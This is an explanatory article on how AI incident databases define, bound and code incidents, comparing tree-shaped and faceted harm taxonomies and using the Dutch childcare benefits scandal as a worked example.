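# Hierarchical and Faceted Harm Taxonomies for Coding AI Incidents

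## What it means to code an AI incident

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm. For example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot made up, or a government's scoring model wrongly flags families for fraud. Several organisations keep public databases of such events. Counting or comparing the events requires labelling each one, which researchers call coding. A coder, who may be a person or a language model, reads the published accounts of an event and assigns it categories from a codebook, which defines the categories and gives rules for awkward cases. The whole set of categories is called a taxonomy or scheme.

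Some schemes are trees, in which each narrow category sits under exactly one broader one, as "broken arm" might sit under "physical harm". Others describe each incident along several independent dimensions, called facets, such as the type of harm, who suffered it and what caused it. The choice matters when a single event harms a family, a public agency and a country's politics at once. But a coder first needs to know what counts as an incident, and the databases use different definitions.

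### Three definitions

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020, collects published reports of harm from AI systems. Its editors' current guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an event in which an AI system "is implicated" in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause. The harm is called "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether it is true.

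The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is an AI hazard.

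The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, an independent public-interest project. It began in June 2019 as one professional's private work on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue entry for the *AIAAIC Repository*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that comes to public notice and "causes or potentially causes harm".

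The three databases' definitions differ most over near misses. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle, and drives through. Three things might happen next, and the definitions classify them differently.

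| What happens at the crossing | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident | Incident, if it becomes public |
| A pedestrian jumps clear at the last second | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident, if it becomes public |
| Nobody is near the crossing | Issue | Hazard | Unclear |

An "issue" in the AIID is a harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. It seems close to the OECD's "hazard", but the two terms differ in the middle row of the table. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the AIID planned to align them. For the AIID to classify a near miss as "near harm", something outside the system must have prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot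 detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

This disagreement affects incident counts. When coders applied CSET's first scheme to 100 AIID incidents, the AI Incident Database's tally was 41 with harm caused, 15 near misses and 44 unclear. An OECD-style count would exclude the 15 near misses, and the 44 unclear cases would remain in doubt. Hoffmann and Frase note that the AIID and AIAAIC show the same steep rise in incidents but quite different totals, which they attribute to different definitions and collection methods. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses.

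### From news report to codes

An incident in the AIID starts when someone submits a document, usually a news article. An editor checks whether it describes a specific event with an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm that occurred or nearly occurred, and adequate evidence. The editor then searches for an existing record of the same event and adds the document to it as a further report or, if there is no such record, opens a new one with its own number. Atherton and McGregor distinguish strictly between reports, which are evidence, and the record, which is the editors' short, normalised account of what happened. The record has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who deployed it, who suffered harm and which systems were involved.

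Coding against a taxonomy comes next, and other people often do it. The coders for the first taxonomy, CSET's, were a "revolving group of Georgetown students", according to McGregor's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (2021). McGregor, who started the database's practice of hosting several taxonomies side by side, argued that reasonable parties will classify the same incident differently. Human coding is slow. By 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents in the database, but only 214 had codes in CSET's later harm taxonomy and 188 in a second scheme about technical failures. Language models now do much of this work. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a model over the raw AIID reports, and MIT's *Incident View* displays the resulting categories, severity scores and possible causes.

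The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a nearly fully automated process, in use since November 2024. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those tagged with AI concepts. One language model filters out irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify the individual articles, and if these labels disagree with the event's label, the event takes the most common label among its articles. A third model writes the title, summary, harm type, severity and affected parties from the top three articles. Whether a borderline event is coded as an incident or a hazard can therefore depend on how most reporters described it.

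All of these routes depend on what somebody chose to publish. Hoffmann and Frase estimated that English-language articles made up over 99 percent of the AIID's reports in 2023, and that the database leans towards harms that make news. The reports also rarely contain much technical detail about the system, so a coder may be right to leave the cause blank.

### Harm, cause, hazard and severity

The example of the car at the red light also helps distinguish four ideas that coding schemes often conflate. The harm is the bad consequence, here the pedestrian's injury. Hoffmann and Frase divide harms into tangible ones, which a third party can observe and verify, such as an injury or financial loss, and intangible ones, such as discrimination. They found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. The cause is whatever produced the harm, here the car's failure to recognise the light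 and perhaps an earlier decision to put it on the road before anyone had tested it in low sun. A cause need not be a malfunction. For example, a fraudster may clone a voice with a tool that works as its makers intended.

The hazard is the source of possible harm, and it exists whether or not anybody gets hurt. In this case it is the blind spot, which is present on every sunny evening. Severity is how bad the harm is, from a bruise to a death. Spread is the number of people or places the harm reaches. Everyday words like "major" don't distinguish severity from spread.

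Some schemes mix these. The OECD defines a "serious AI incident" by the same four kinds of harm with a higher threshold, so one label covers both type and severity. Its "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope, which adds the scale of the harm. Among the seven top-level domains in MIT's domain taxonomy, "Discrimination and toxicity" is mostly a kind of harm, while "Malicious actors and misuse" is a kind of cause. Sidhu and colleagues class this taxonomy as harm-based, which seems only partly right, because a coder who files a voice-cloning scam under "Malicious actors and misuse" records who did it but not that the victim lost money.

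Other designs record different aspects of an incident separately. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) treats the type, severity and impact of a harm as separate details to report. MIT's tracker scores severity across ten categories of harm and lists possible causes separately.

### Where one incident ends

An incident count depends on where someone decided each record starts and stops. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure should count once or many times. This is at least as much a problem of counting as of definition, though it is usually called the latter. If a translation tool makes the same offensive error for ten thousand users, the total could defensibly rise by one or by ten thousand.

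Paeth and colleagues describe the difficulties that incident editors face. Some episodes have no clear dates. Influence campaigns, for example, run for years and change over time, and journalists cover them as one long story. Some systems fail repeatedly in the same way. The AIID has separate entries for separate crashes involving the same car models, but a single entry for a US regulator's probe into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the editors could not tell those crashes apart from the reporting. And some harms are spread so thinly across a population that there may be no individual victim to identify.

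The AIID uses default rules to decide what counts as one incident. A later lawsuit or official inquiry about the same event is added to the existing record. A new event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms is a "variant" of the known incident. A coordinated campaign may be one incident, and since version 2 of the guide, in October 2026, a campaign and one of its events may each have a record if both are useful to look up. Separate records make sense for retrieval, but anyone adding up harms has to avoid counting the same one twice.

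The OECD's monitor has the same problem and relies less on human judgement. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. The monitor does compare each new event with the ten closest existing summaries, and a language model decides whether to merge them. Even so, a scandal that emerges in stages over several years is among the cases most likely to be split into several events.

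### Harm levels

Harm level means the scale at which harm falls. Perset and Aranda list individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society and the environment as possible victims of an AI incident. Four levels cover all of these victims. At the individual level, a particular person loses money, health or liberty. At the group level, harm falls on people because of something they share, as when a hiring tool marks down women applicants. At the institution level, it falls on an organisation, such as a court, a company or a government agency. The last level covers society and ecosystems, the large systems on which many people depend.

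"Ecosystem" can mean three quite different things. It may mean the information environment. The AIID uses tags such as "Information integrity", and Paeth and colleagues discuss a record of YouTube's recommendations allegedly pushing election-fraud content towards the users already most sceptical of the result. It may mean a market, and Hoffmann and Frase note that algorithmic trading systems have played a part in stock and currency crashes. Or it may mean the natural environment, where pollution is the obvious harm. A scheme with a single "ecosystem" code would add these together, so the total would mean very little.

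The level of a harm is also separate from the number of people harmed. If twenty thousand people are given wrongful debts, that is first of all twenty thousand individual harms. It is also a harm to society only if it has a further effect, such as a loss of trust in government or damage to an election.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit case shows nearly all of these difficulties. Under the benefit, introduced in 2005, parents paid for daycare and claimed part of the cost back, and the tax authority policed the claims under severe anti-fraud rules. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority adopted a "risk classification model" with self-learning elements in 2013, which scored applicants by how likely their claims were to be inaccurate. A 2021 legal commentary stored by the AI Incident Database, drawing on a report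 by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, explains that officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. Holding a second nationality counted as a risk factor, as did a low income. *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (NL Times, 2021) relayed findings by the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that an algorithm in use from April 2013 to July 2020 gave low earners high risk scores and spared people with high incomes.

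The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Published totals range from over 20,000 parents to 26,000 families. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* reports that some of the debts reached six figures. Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) notes that people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. Paeth and colleagues report that many children went into foster care as a result of the accusations. The Dutch parliament called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned on 15 January 2021.

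It is harder to determine how much of this the algorithm caused. A 2022 Politico article, also held by the AI Incident Database (AIID), opens with a mother who received her repayment demand in 2012, a year before the authority adopted the model. According to the trade outlet BTW Media, a 2024 parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of the state, including politicians who pressed for tougher enforcement and judges who upheld harsh outcomes. The AIID's summary attributes the false accusations "in part" to the algorithm, and the evidence supports little more than that.

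The harm reached every level. Families went into debt, and people with a second nationality faced discrimination as a group. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the Dutch Tax Authority as the system's deployer on the agency's page, and the incident record also names it as a harmed party. The government's fall is harder to code because it could be treated as political harm to the country or as a response, which the AIID defines as a concrete action taken because of an incident. That choice determines whether the case includes political harm at the society level.

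Deciding where an incident begins and ends is no easier. The AI Incident Database's record of Incident 101 dates the case to 1 September 2018, five years after the model came into use, and covers all the families in a single entry. An automated classifier assigned its codes from MIT's scheme, and no person has corrected them. Two of the entry's six supporting reports, both from Wired in 2023, are about an algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used to pick welfare recipients for investigation. That was a different system, with a different operator and a different benefit, and under the database's current rules it would normally have its own record.

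## Single-parent hierarchies, facets and mixed designs

The AI Incident Database holds codes for the Dutch benefits case from four taxonomies. MIT's puts the case under "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", one of 24 subdomains, which belongs to "Discrimination and toxicity", one of seven domains. CSET's later scheme uses separate fields. On the database's *Incident 101* page, one field gives the traits that exposed people to the harm ("nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status") and another gives the sector, public administration. MIT's code is useful for counting cases of discrimination, while CSET's fields help someone find every case that harmed immigrants, whatever the harm was.

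### Trees and polyhierarchies

In a hierarchy, whatever belongs to a narrow category also belongs to the broader category above it. In a single-parent hierarchy, or tree, every category below the top has exactly one parent, while a polyhierarchy allows more than one. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* describes a large polyhierarchical medical vocabulary that researchers use to compare health data across countries. *Structures of Controlled Vocabularies* (2005), from NISO, the US standards body for library and information work, classifies both arrangements as taxonomies. By that definition a purely faceted scheme isn't a taxonomy, though people who work on AI incidents use the word for any set of codes.

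Medicine offers the clearest case for allowing several parents. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) uses the example of hepatorenal syndrome, kidney failure in patients with severe liver disease. If a vocabulary has the categories "liver disease" and "renal disease", the syndrome must go under both. With liver disease as its only parent, it would be missing from every count of kidney disease.

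Other researchers held that a classification should follow the essence of each concept and that users could add their own groupings separately. Cimino replied that people disagree about what the essences are, and that the essence of hepatorenal syndrome is a union of two others. Cimino conceded that computers handle strict hierarchies more easily, but thought this small consolation "if the vocabulary is unusable". The proposed compromise was to let several hierarchies coexist and designate one for calculations that need a single tree. SNOMED's *Medical Vocabularies*, a training guide based on the January 2026 rules for the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, still goes through Cimino's list of requirements heading by heading.

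### Facets

A facet is the set of categories that results from dividing something by a single characteristic. Hudon's encyclopedia article *Facet* quotes a dictionary example in which dividing people by age gives children, adolescents and adults. A faceted scheme has several facets, and a coder gives each incident a value on each one.

The idea comes from libraries. S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician who became a librarian, published the Colon Classification in 1933. Other library schemes mostly listed complete subjects for librarians to choose from. With Ranganathan's scheme, the librarian split a subject into parts, looked up the code for each part in its own short list, and joined the codes with punctuation marks. The parts belonged to five categories: personality (the main thing the subject is about), matter, energy (processes and actions), space and time. A book on the x-ray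 treatment of lung tuberculosis in India in the 1950s has a code with separate parts for the lungs, the disease, the treatment, the x-rays, the country and the decade. Hjørland, in *Facet analysis*, traces the inspiration to Meccano, a construction toy that Ranganathan saw in a London shop in 1924.

Ranganathan built subjects from building blocks because knowledge keeps growing, so nobody can list its subjects in advance. The blocks could be combined to express subjects that did not exist when the scheme was printed. Hjørland objects that this works only when a new subject is a combination of old elements. Some new subjects need a new concept, and then a faceted scheme needs revising like any other. The same applies to AI incidents. If someone wrote a list of causes before anyone had tricked a chatbot with instructions hidden in a web page, no combination of those causes would describe the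 trick.

Ranganathan first used the word "facet" in 1944, according to Hudon, and others had used similar devices earlier. Otto Kaiser indexed documents by thing, process and country at the end of the nineteenth century. Librarians have not settled what the word means. The definitions in Hudon's survey range from five universal categories to the name of a database field.

The stricter sense of "facet" is more useful for incident coding. Brian Vickery, a British follower of Ranganathan whom Hjørland quotes, required each facet to be based on a single characteristic and its terms to be mutually exclusive. A field called "type" with the values "financial loss", "fraud" and "minor" fails that test because it mixes a harm, a cause and a degree of severity, so a small online scam would fit all three.

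### Combining codes at the time of recording

Post-coordination means combining simple codes into a description when making the record. In Cimino's example, a patient has pneumonia in the lower lobe of the left lung. If the vocabulary has no code for exactly that, the doctor can select "Pneumonia" and add the modifier "Left Lower Lobe". In pre-coordination, the makers of the vocabulary have already created "Left Lower Lobe Pneumonia" as a single code.

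Pre-coordination and post-coordination both have drawbacks. If the makers try to anticipate every kind of fracture in every bone, the list becomes enormous and includes absurd terms such as "compound greenstick fracture of the stapes", a bone in the middle ear. Cimino's more modest version of pre-coordination adds compound terms only as people need them, but if this is done haphazardly, the list usually falls behind and ends up with an uneven mix of coarse and fine terms. Post-coordination keeps the list short, but the coder has more to do, and somebody has to decide what the simple codes are. For example, "white" is a sensible code to use in building "white conjunctiva" but not Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a heart condition named after three doctors.

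Mixing the two methods leads to duplicate descriptions. If the vocabulary gains the code "Left Lower Lobe Pneumonia" some years later, earlier records will have the two-part description and later ones the single code, so searches have to include both. An AI incident database would have the same problem if its editors added "voice-cloning scam" after years of recording "impersonation" together with "financial loss".

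Librarians and people in medical computing use "pre-coordinate" and "post-coordinate" differently. Will (2013), in *Rigorous facet analysis as the basis for constructing knowledge organization systems*, uses "pre-coordinate" for a classification that joins facets by fixed rules, because the compound exists before any reader starts to search. Librarians therefore call Ranganathan's book codes pre-coordinate, although a classifier assembles them part by part. In medical computing, the same assembly is called post-coordination. Incident coding is closer to the medical case, since the coder combines the values while making the record and the record doesn't need a place on a shelf.

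### One parent and one label

People often confuse "single-parent" with "single-label". A scheme is single-parent if each category sits under only one broader category, and single-label if a coder may give each incident only one category. Any tree can have a multi-label rule, as in MIT's scheme, where the model that codes the AIID's incidents picks a primary subdomain and may add others. A polyhierarchy can also have a single-label rule. A coder could give a voice-cloning scam one label, and the incident would still count under both parent categories, "financial loss" and "impersonation".

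A category should have a second parent when every case in it belongs under both parents. Hepatorenal syndrome meets this test because it involves the liver and the kidneys in every patient. The Dutch case involved discrimination and debt, but most discrimination has nothing to do with debt, so the coder needs a second label for that case. Making "financial loss" a second parent of "discrimination" would miscode most other discrimination cases.

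A facet can itself be a small tree. A cause facet might divide into technical and human causes, and technical causes into poor data, flawed design and malfunction. A facet can be single-label or multi-label, depending on whether the coder may enter more than one value. Many practical schemes are mixed designs, with a tree for the main category and a few flat facets for attributes such as sector or date.

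### What a tree has to list

An example scheme has four facets of six values each. The values for harmed party are the six that the OECD lists, and the values of the other three facets are invented.

| Facet | Values |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Physical injury, psychological harm, financial loss, discrimination, family breakdown, damage to institutions |
| Harmed party | Individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society, environment |
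| Cause | Poor data, flawed design, malfunction, misuse, overreliance, harsh rules |
| Sector | Public administration, health care, finance, transport, policing, media |

A faceted codebook with six values each for type of harm, harmed party, cause and sector has to define 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 terms. With one value on each facet, a coder can express 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations. A single-label tree that draws the same distinctions needs all 1,296 as its narrowest categories. If it divides by the four facets in that order, it also needs 6, 36 and 216 categories at the levels above, which makes 1,554 in all. Adding a seventh cause requires one more definition in the faceted codebook and 216 more of the narrowest categories in the tree.

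In practice nobody builds such a tree. Designers keep the common combinations and leave out the rest, which is often sensible, since some combinations, such as psychological harm to the environment, aren't needed. But they have to guess in advance which combinations will matter. The figure of 1,296 also somewhat overstates the practical advantage of facets. A database with 750 incidents, as the AIID had in 2024, would average less than one incident per combination, so analysts would mostly count one or two facets at a time.

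The comparison also changes if the tree is multi-label. With 24 categories and no limit on labels, a coder can choose any of 2²⁴ − 1 non-empty sets, more than 16 million. Each facet adds a question that the coder has to answer for every incident. If an incident in a multi-label tree has no label for the harmed party, there may have been no clear victim, or the coder may not have thought about it. An empty facet is a visible gap, and a codebook can require the coder to write "unknown".

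A tree also fixes the order in which incidents are divided. Suppose the invented tree divides them by type of harm at the top and by harmed party below that. All the cases of financial loss are then in one branch, but harm to organisations is spread over six, one under each type of harm. Incidents with a flawed design are spread over 36 branches, and those in health care over 216. A different order would only change which categories are spread out.

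The classification theorist Mills illustrated the same limitation with a telephone directory. It lists people by surname and then first name, so it is easy to find the Jansens but hard to find everyone called Maria. Librarians call the sequence of facets the citation order. According to Hjørland, Mills admitted that so many orders are possible that none is clearly best. Libraries had to choose one anyway because a book can stand on only one shelf. A database can sort records by any field, so if incident coders store the facets separately, each user can choose the order.

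### The case for trees

Trees remain common because each category has one place, so a coder can find it by working down from the top. Its place also helps to explain its meaning. Cimino points out that "cell" under "anatomic entity" is a different thing from "cell" under "room" or "power source". Trees also allow simple codes. If 1280 sits under 1200, and 1200 under 1000, a search for codes that begin with 1 finds the whole branch. Cimino nevertheless advises against such codes, because a decimal digit allows only ten categories at each level and because moving a category means changing its number.

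A more important advantage is that the totals add up. Roll-up means adding the counts of narrow categories into the count of their parent. If every category has one parent and every incident has one label, the parents' counts add up to the number of incidents. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose voice-cloning scams have two parents, financial loss and impersonation. If a database has 40 incidents of financial loss and 25 of impersonation, and 10 voice-cloning scams are included in both counts, the counts add up to 65 but there are only 55 incidents. A program can avoid this error by counting each incident once, but a reader adding up the figures in a published chart cannot tell how many incidents were counted twice.

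Two medical schemes follow this division of labour. *Evaluating alignment quality between iconic language and reference terminologies using similarity metrics* describes ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, as a single-parent scheme built for mortality statistics. MeSH, the subject headings that librarians use to index medical articles, is a polyhierarchy of about 27,000 terms. Mortality statistics need to count each death once, but people searching for articles on hepatorenal syndrome can reach them through either parent term.

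Trees are probably also quicker to teach. With MIT's scheme, a new coder chooses among seven domains and then among three or four subdomains on average. The invented faceted scheme requires four decisions, each with its own definitions and awkward cases. The weakness of a tree is that a coder who picks the wrong domain can't correct the mistake at the next level. Someone who decides that a case is about misuse never sees the subdomains on discrimination.

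### Mutually exclusive and exhaustive

Textbooks on classification usually require categories to be mutually exclusive (no item belongs to more than one) and collectively exhaustive (every item belongs to at least one). Every item then has exactly one category, which makes the totals of a single-label scheme trustworthy.

Broad categories can easily be exclusive and exhaustive, as "physical harm" and "other harm" are, but they give a reader very little information. Finer categories are harder to keep apart because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 21 with seven categories to 276 with 24, and the codebook must define a boundary for any pair that coders might confuse. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident taxonomies can satisfy both conditions without becoming too coarse to be informative.

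Part of the difficulty comes from sorting whole incidents. Financial loss and discrimination are fairly distinct kinds of harm, but one incident can include both, so more careful definitions won't make the categories exclusive. A scheme can allow several labels per incident, or coders can classify each harm separately and record which incident it belongs to. Classifying harms separately can make the categories exclusive again, but the total is then the number of harms, which is larger than the number of incidents.

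Exhaustiveness usually depends on a residual category such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". Cimino wanted vocabularies to exclude these categories because their meaning depends on what the remaining categories leave out. When editors add a new category, "other" covers less, so its old records no longer mean the same as its new ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI. A scheme based on methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents in "other". Frequent revision would prevent that but make it hard to compare years. Faceted schemes have the same problem, although a revision can be confined to the facet that is out of date.

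### The Dutch case coded four ways

The Dutch benefits case shows what information each design keeps. The two versions with a tree use the MIT codes in the AIID, and the other two use the invented facets.

A tree with one label would record only the primary code, which the AI Incident Database gives as "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". A count of discrimination incidents would include the case once. The code does not show that anyone lost money, or that the operator was a public body. It also fits some victims better than others. Amnesty International describes parents who had to repay large sums at once because of a missing signature on a contract, which could happen to a parent of any nationality.

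The tree allows several labels per incident, and the model also assigned "Loss of human agency and autonomy" and "Lack of capability or robustness". The case now turns up in three searches and adds three to any total of labels. Debt still has no label, although the model could have added one. A CSET coder did write "financial harm and intangible harm" on the same record, but in a notes field, which a program cannot easily count. The record also lists a harm and a technical weakness together without marking which is which.

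Suppose a faceted codebook lets a coder enter several values on each facet. For this case, the types of harm are financial loss, psychological harm, family breakdown, discrimination and damage to institutions. The harmed parties are individuals, groups, organisations and society, the causes are flawed design and harsh rules, and the sector is public administration. An analyst can find the case by searching on any facet or combination of facets, for example for harmed organisations in public administration. But five types of harm and four kinds of party make 20 possible pairs, and the record does not show which of them occurred. For example, it does not rule out an organisation that suffered family breakdown. If the codebook allowed only one value per facet, the pair would be clear, but the coder would have to leave out either the financial loss or the discrimination.

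In a design that repeats facets for each harmed party, the coder fills in one row per party and records the sector once for the whole incident.

| Who | Harmed party | Type of harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused parents | Individuals | Financial loss, psychological harm, family breakdown | Harsh rules |
| Their children | Individuals | Family breakdown | Harsh rules |
| Applicants of non-Dutch nationality | Groups | Discrimination | Flawed design |
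| Tax authority | Organisations | Damage to institutions | Unknown |
| Dutch public | Society | Damage to institutions | No value fits |

Only six of the 20 pairs remain. The causes are now attached to particular harms, which matters here because Amnesty International blames the racial profiling on the discriminatory model but the debts largely on harsh repayment rules. The last row shows a gap in the invented scheme. Amnesty International holds that the secrecy around the model violated the rule of law, but the cause facet has no value for secrecy.

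The rows still do not show how one harm led to another. Amnesty International reports that stress led to divorces and that some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage. To record these chains, a coder would need to link rows where one harm contributed to another. The table also takes far more work than a tree with one label. It requires 16 decisions, three for each of five parties and one for the sector, while the tree requires one.

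Before making any of those decisions, the coder has to choose which parties to list, and more than one list is reasonable. The AI Incident Database lists two, the tax authority and "Dutch families". An article from the University of Amsterdam (2023) mentions the removal of children alongside debt and broken marriages, which is a reason to give the children their own row. A coder who treated parents and children as one party would have four rows instead of five, even if both coders agreed on the facts.

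## How existing AI incident schemes are built

The CSET, AIAAIC and MIT schemes each have several facets, one of which, mainly about the type of harm, is a two-level tree. The other schemes in use consist of flat lists. None of these schemes allows a category to have two parents. Few have a field for harm level, and where a record does show it, it usually comes from a field added for another purpose.

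### Two trees of harm

Hoffmann and Frase developed the CSET AI Harm Framework after a year in which annotators coded about 100 incidents from the AIID. An AI harm in this framework has four elements: an entity that suffers it, a harm that occurred or could occur, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link exists if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The framework excludes this crash because nothing the train's AI did led to it. The framework includes the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car had trouble recognising jaywalkers.

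The harm tree divides into tangible and intangible harm. The tangible branch contains injuries and dangers to people, lost money, and physical damage to property, infrastructure or nature. The intangible branch contains harmful content, biased treatment, loss of privacy, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Both branches have an "Other" category. Each harm is either tangible or intangible, but an incident can include several harms. In the Dutch benefits case, the families' debts count as tangible harm and the discrimination against immigrants as intangible harm. A harm in one branch can also cause a harm in the other, as when psychological harm leads to medical bills, but the four elements don't include that connection.

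Hoffmann and Frase expected organisations to adapt the framework. Their own adaptation, which the AIID hosts as CSETv1, has a narrower tree. It keeps all the tangible harms and counts even scraped skin as an injury. Among intangible harms, it covers only harmful content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Privacy violations and psychological harm have no category of their own. Discrimination sometimes also violates civil rights, but Hoffmann and Frase gave it a separate category because they wanted to study it.

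In CSETv1, the coding of the other facets depends on whether the harm is tangible or intangible. Coders distinguish harm that occurred, near misses and more remote possibilities only for tangible harm, because news reports rarely contain enough detail to do so for intangible harm. The entity harmed must be potentially identifiable if the harm is tangible, such as a patient whom a faulty tool misdiagnosed, but can be a group with a shared characteristic if the harm is intangible. When Google's AdSense showed advertisements for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names that suggest the person is Black, the harmed entity was everyone with such a name.

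The harmed entity is also the best evidence of harm level in CSET's codes. Hoffmann and Frase list individuals, groups, companies, government agencies and the natural environment among the common entities, but not society as a whole. They left severity and spread for a future version. Even so, Perset and colleagues counted 70 criteria in CSETv1, including the sector and how far a human could intervene in the system's actions.

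AIAAIC's taxonomy has a larger tree and concentrates on harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid et al., 2024) describes how a working group of more than 25 volunteers developed it from the roughly 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository. The tree has nine harm types at the top and 69 specific harms below them. The victims mentioned in the definitions differ considerably from one type to another.

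| Harm type | Who or what suffers, according to the definition |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | An individual, group or entity |
| Physical | An individual or group, or physical property |
| Psychological | An individual, organisation or society |
| Reputational | An individual, group or organisation |
| Financial and Business | An individual, group, business or other organisation |
| Human Rights and Civil Liberties | Not specified |
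| Societal and Cultural | Societies, communities and economies |
| Political and Economic | Political beliefs, political institutions and government services |
| Environmental | The environment |

The first six types are kinds of harm, and most of them can occur at several harm levels. The last three depend on where the harm falls. The top of the tree therefore divides harm by two characteristics at once, which fails Vickery's test for a facet. Adding up the last three types would not count all harms to society, because psychological harm to a society is in a different branch. "Economies" appears in one type and "Economic" in another.

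Mixing the two characteristics separates similar harms. "Personal health deterioration" is a specific harm under Physical, while damage to public health is under Societal and Cultural. Abercrombie and colleagues regard these as distinct concepts, one about individuals and the other about groups or communities, but add that damage to public health is also likely when personal health deterioration affects many people. A coder then has to decide how many sick people make a public health problem, even though harm level doesn't depend on the number of people harmed. A further effect, such as full hospitals or a loss of trust in vaccines, would be a clearer sign of harm to public health.

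AIAAIC lets annotators list as many harms as they find in an incident, including several of the same type, so an annotator who is unsure whether a harm belongs under personal or public health can enter both. Annotators also mark each harm as actual if the sources explicitly state that it happened, or potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. The taxonomy deliberately omits categories for causes so that it can apply to any technology.

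### Facets for causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, by contrast, classifies how a system came to fail and has no categories for harm. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes its three linked facets. The goal is what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. The method is how its makers built it, for example with a transformer. The failure cause is a technical reason for the harm, such as "Concept Drift", in which conditions change after training so that what the model learned no longer holds.

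Outsiders seldom know the technical cause of an incident, so the coder infers it in stages, starting with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from news reports. If a translation system makes an offensive mistake, for example, the coder looks up the methods used in earlier translation incidents in the database and combines them with expert knowledge to choose the likely method. The coder then looks up incidents with similar methods and infers the failure cause in the same way. Each label has a comment and a link to the passages that support it. It is also marked "known" if the coder is nearly certain, or "potential" if the coder is less sure but thinks the label is more likely than most.

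Fifty-one percent of the labels on the first 41 incidents were "potential". The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. Coders could add new labels as they went, because Pittaras and McGregor wanted the lists to develop along with the field.

One weakness of the method is that later coders will consult an early coder's wrong guess, so incidents with the same goal may come to look more alike than they were. Analysts can partly correct for this by leaving out the labels marked "potential". That word can mislead anyone combining databases, because in GMF it describes the coder's confidence in a label, while in AIAAIC's and CSET's schemes it describes harm that has not happened.

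GMF covers only technical causes, so it could record a biased model in the Dutch case but not the harsh repayment rules or the secrecy. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that incidents also have organisational causes and planned to add labels from people who work on ethics and governance.

MIT's causal taxonomy is simpler, with three facets of three values each. Entity records whether the main cause was an AI, a human or something else. Intent records whether the outcome was intentional, unintentional or other. Timing records whether the problem arose before deployment, after it or at some other time. A coder enters one value per facet, so there are 27 possible combinations. On the AI Incident Database's page for MIT's scheme, the counts for each facet add up to 988 incidents.

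Allowing only one value per facet means the counts add up to the number of incidents, but coders must choose one value even when people and software both contributed. In the Dutch case, a model gave applicants high scores, officials chose the model, and other officials acted on its scores. The entity value "Other" includes ambiguous cases, but the language model that codes the AIID's incidents used it for only 8 of the 988, which seems low. It coded 699 as AI and 281 as human.

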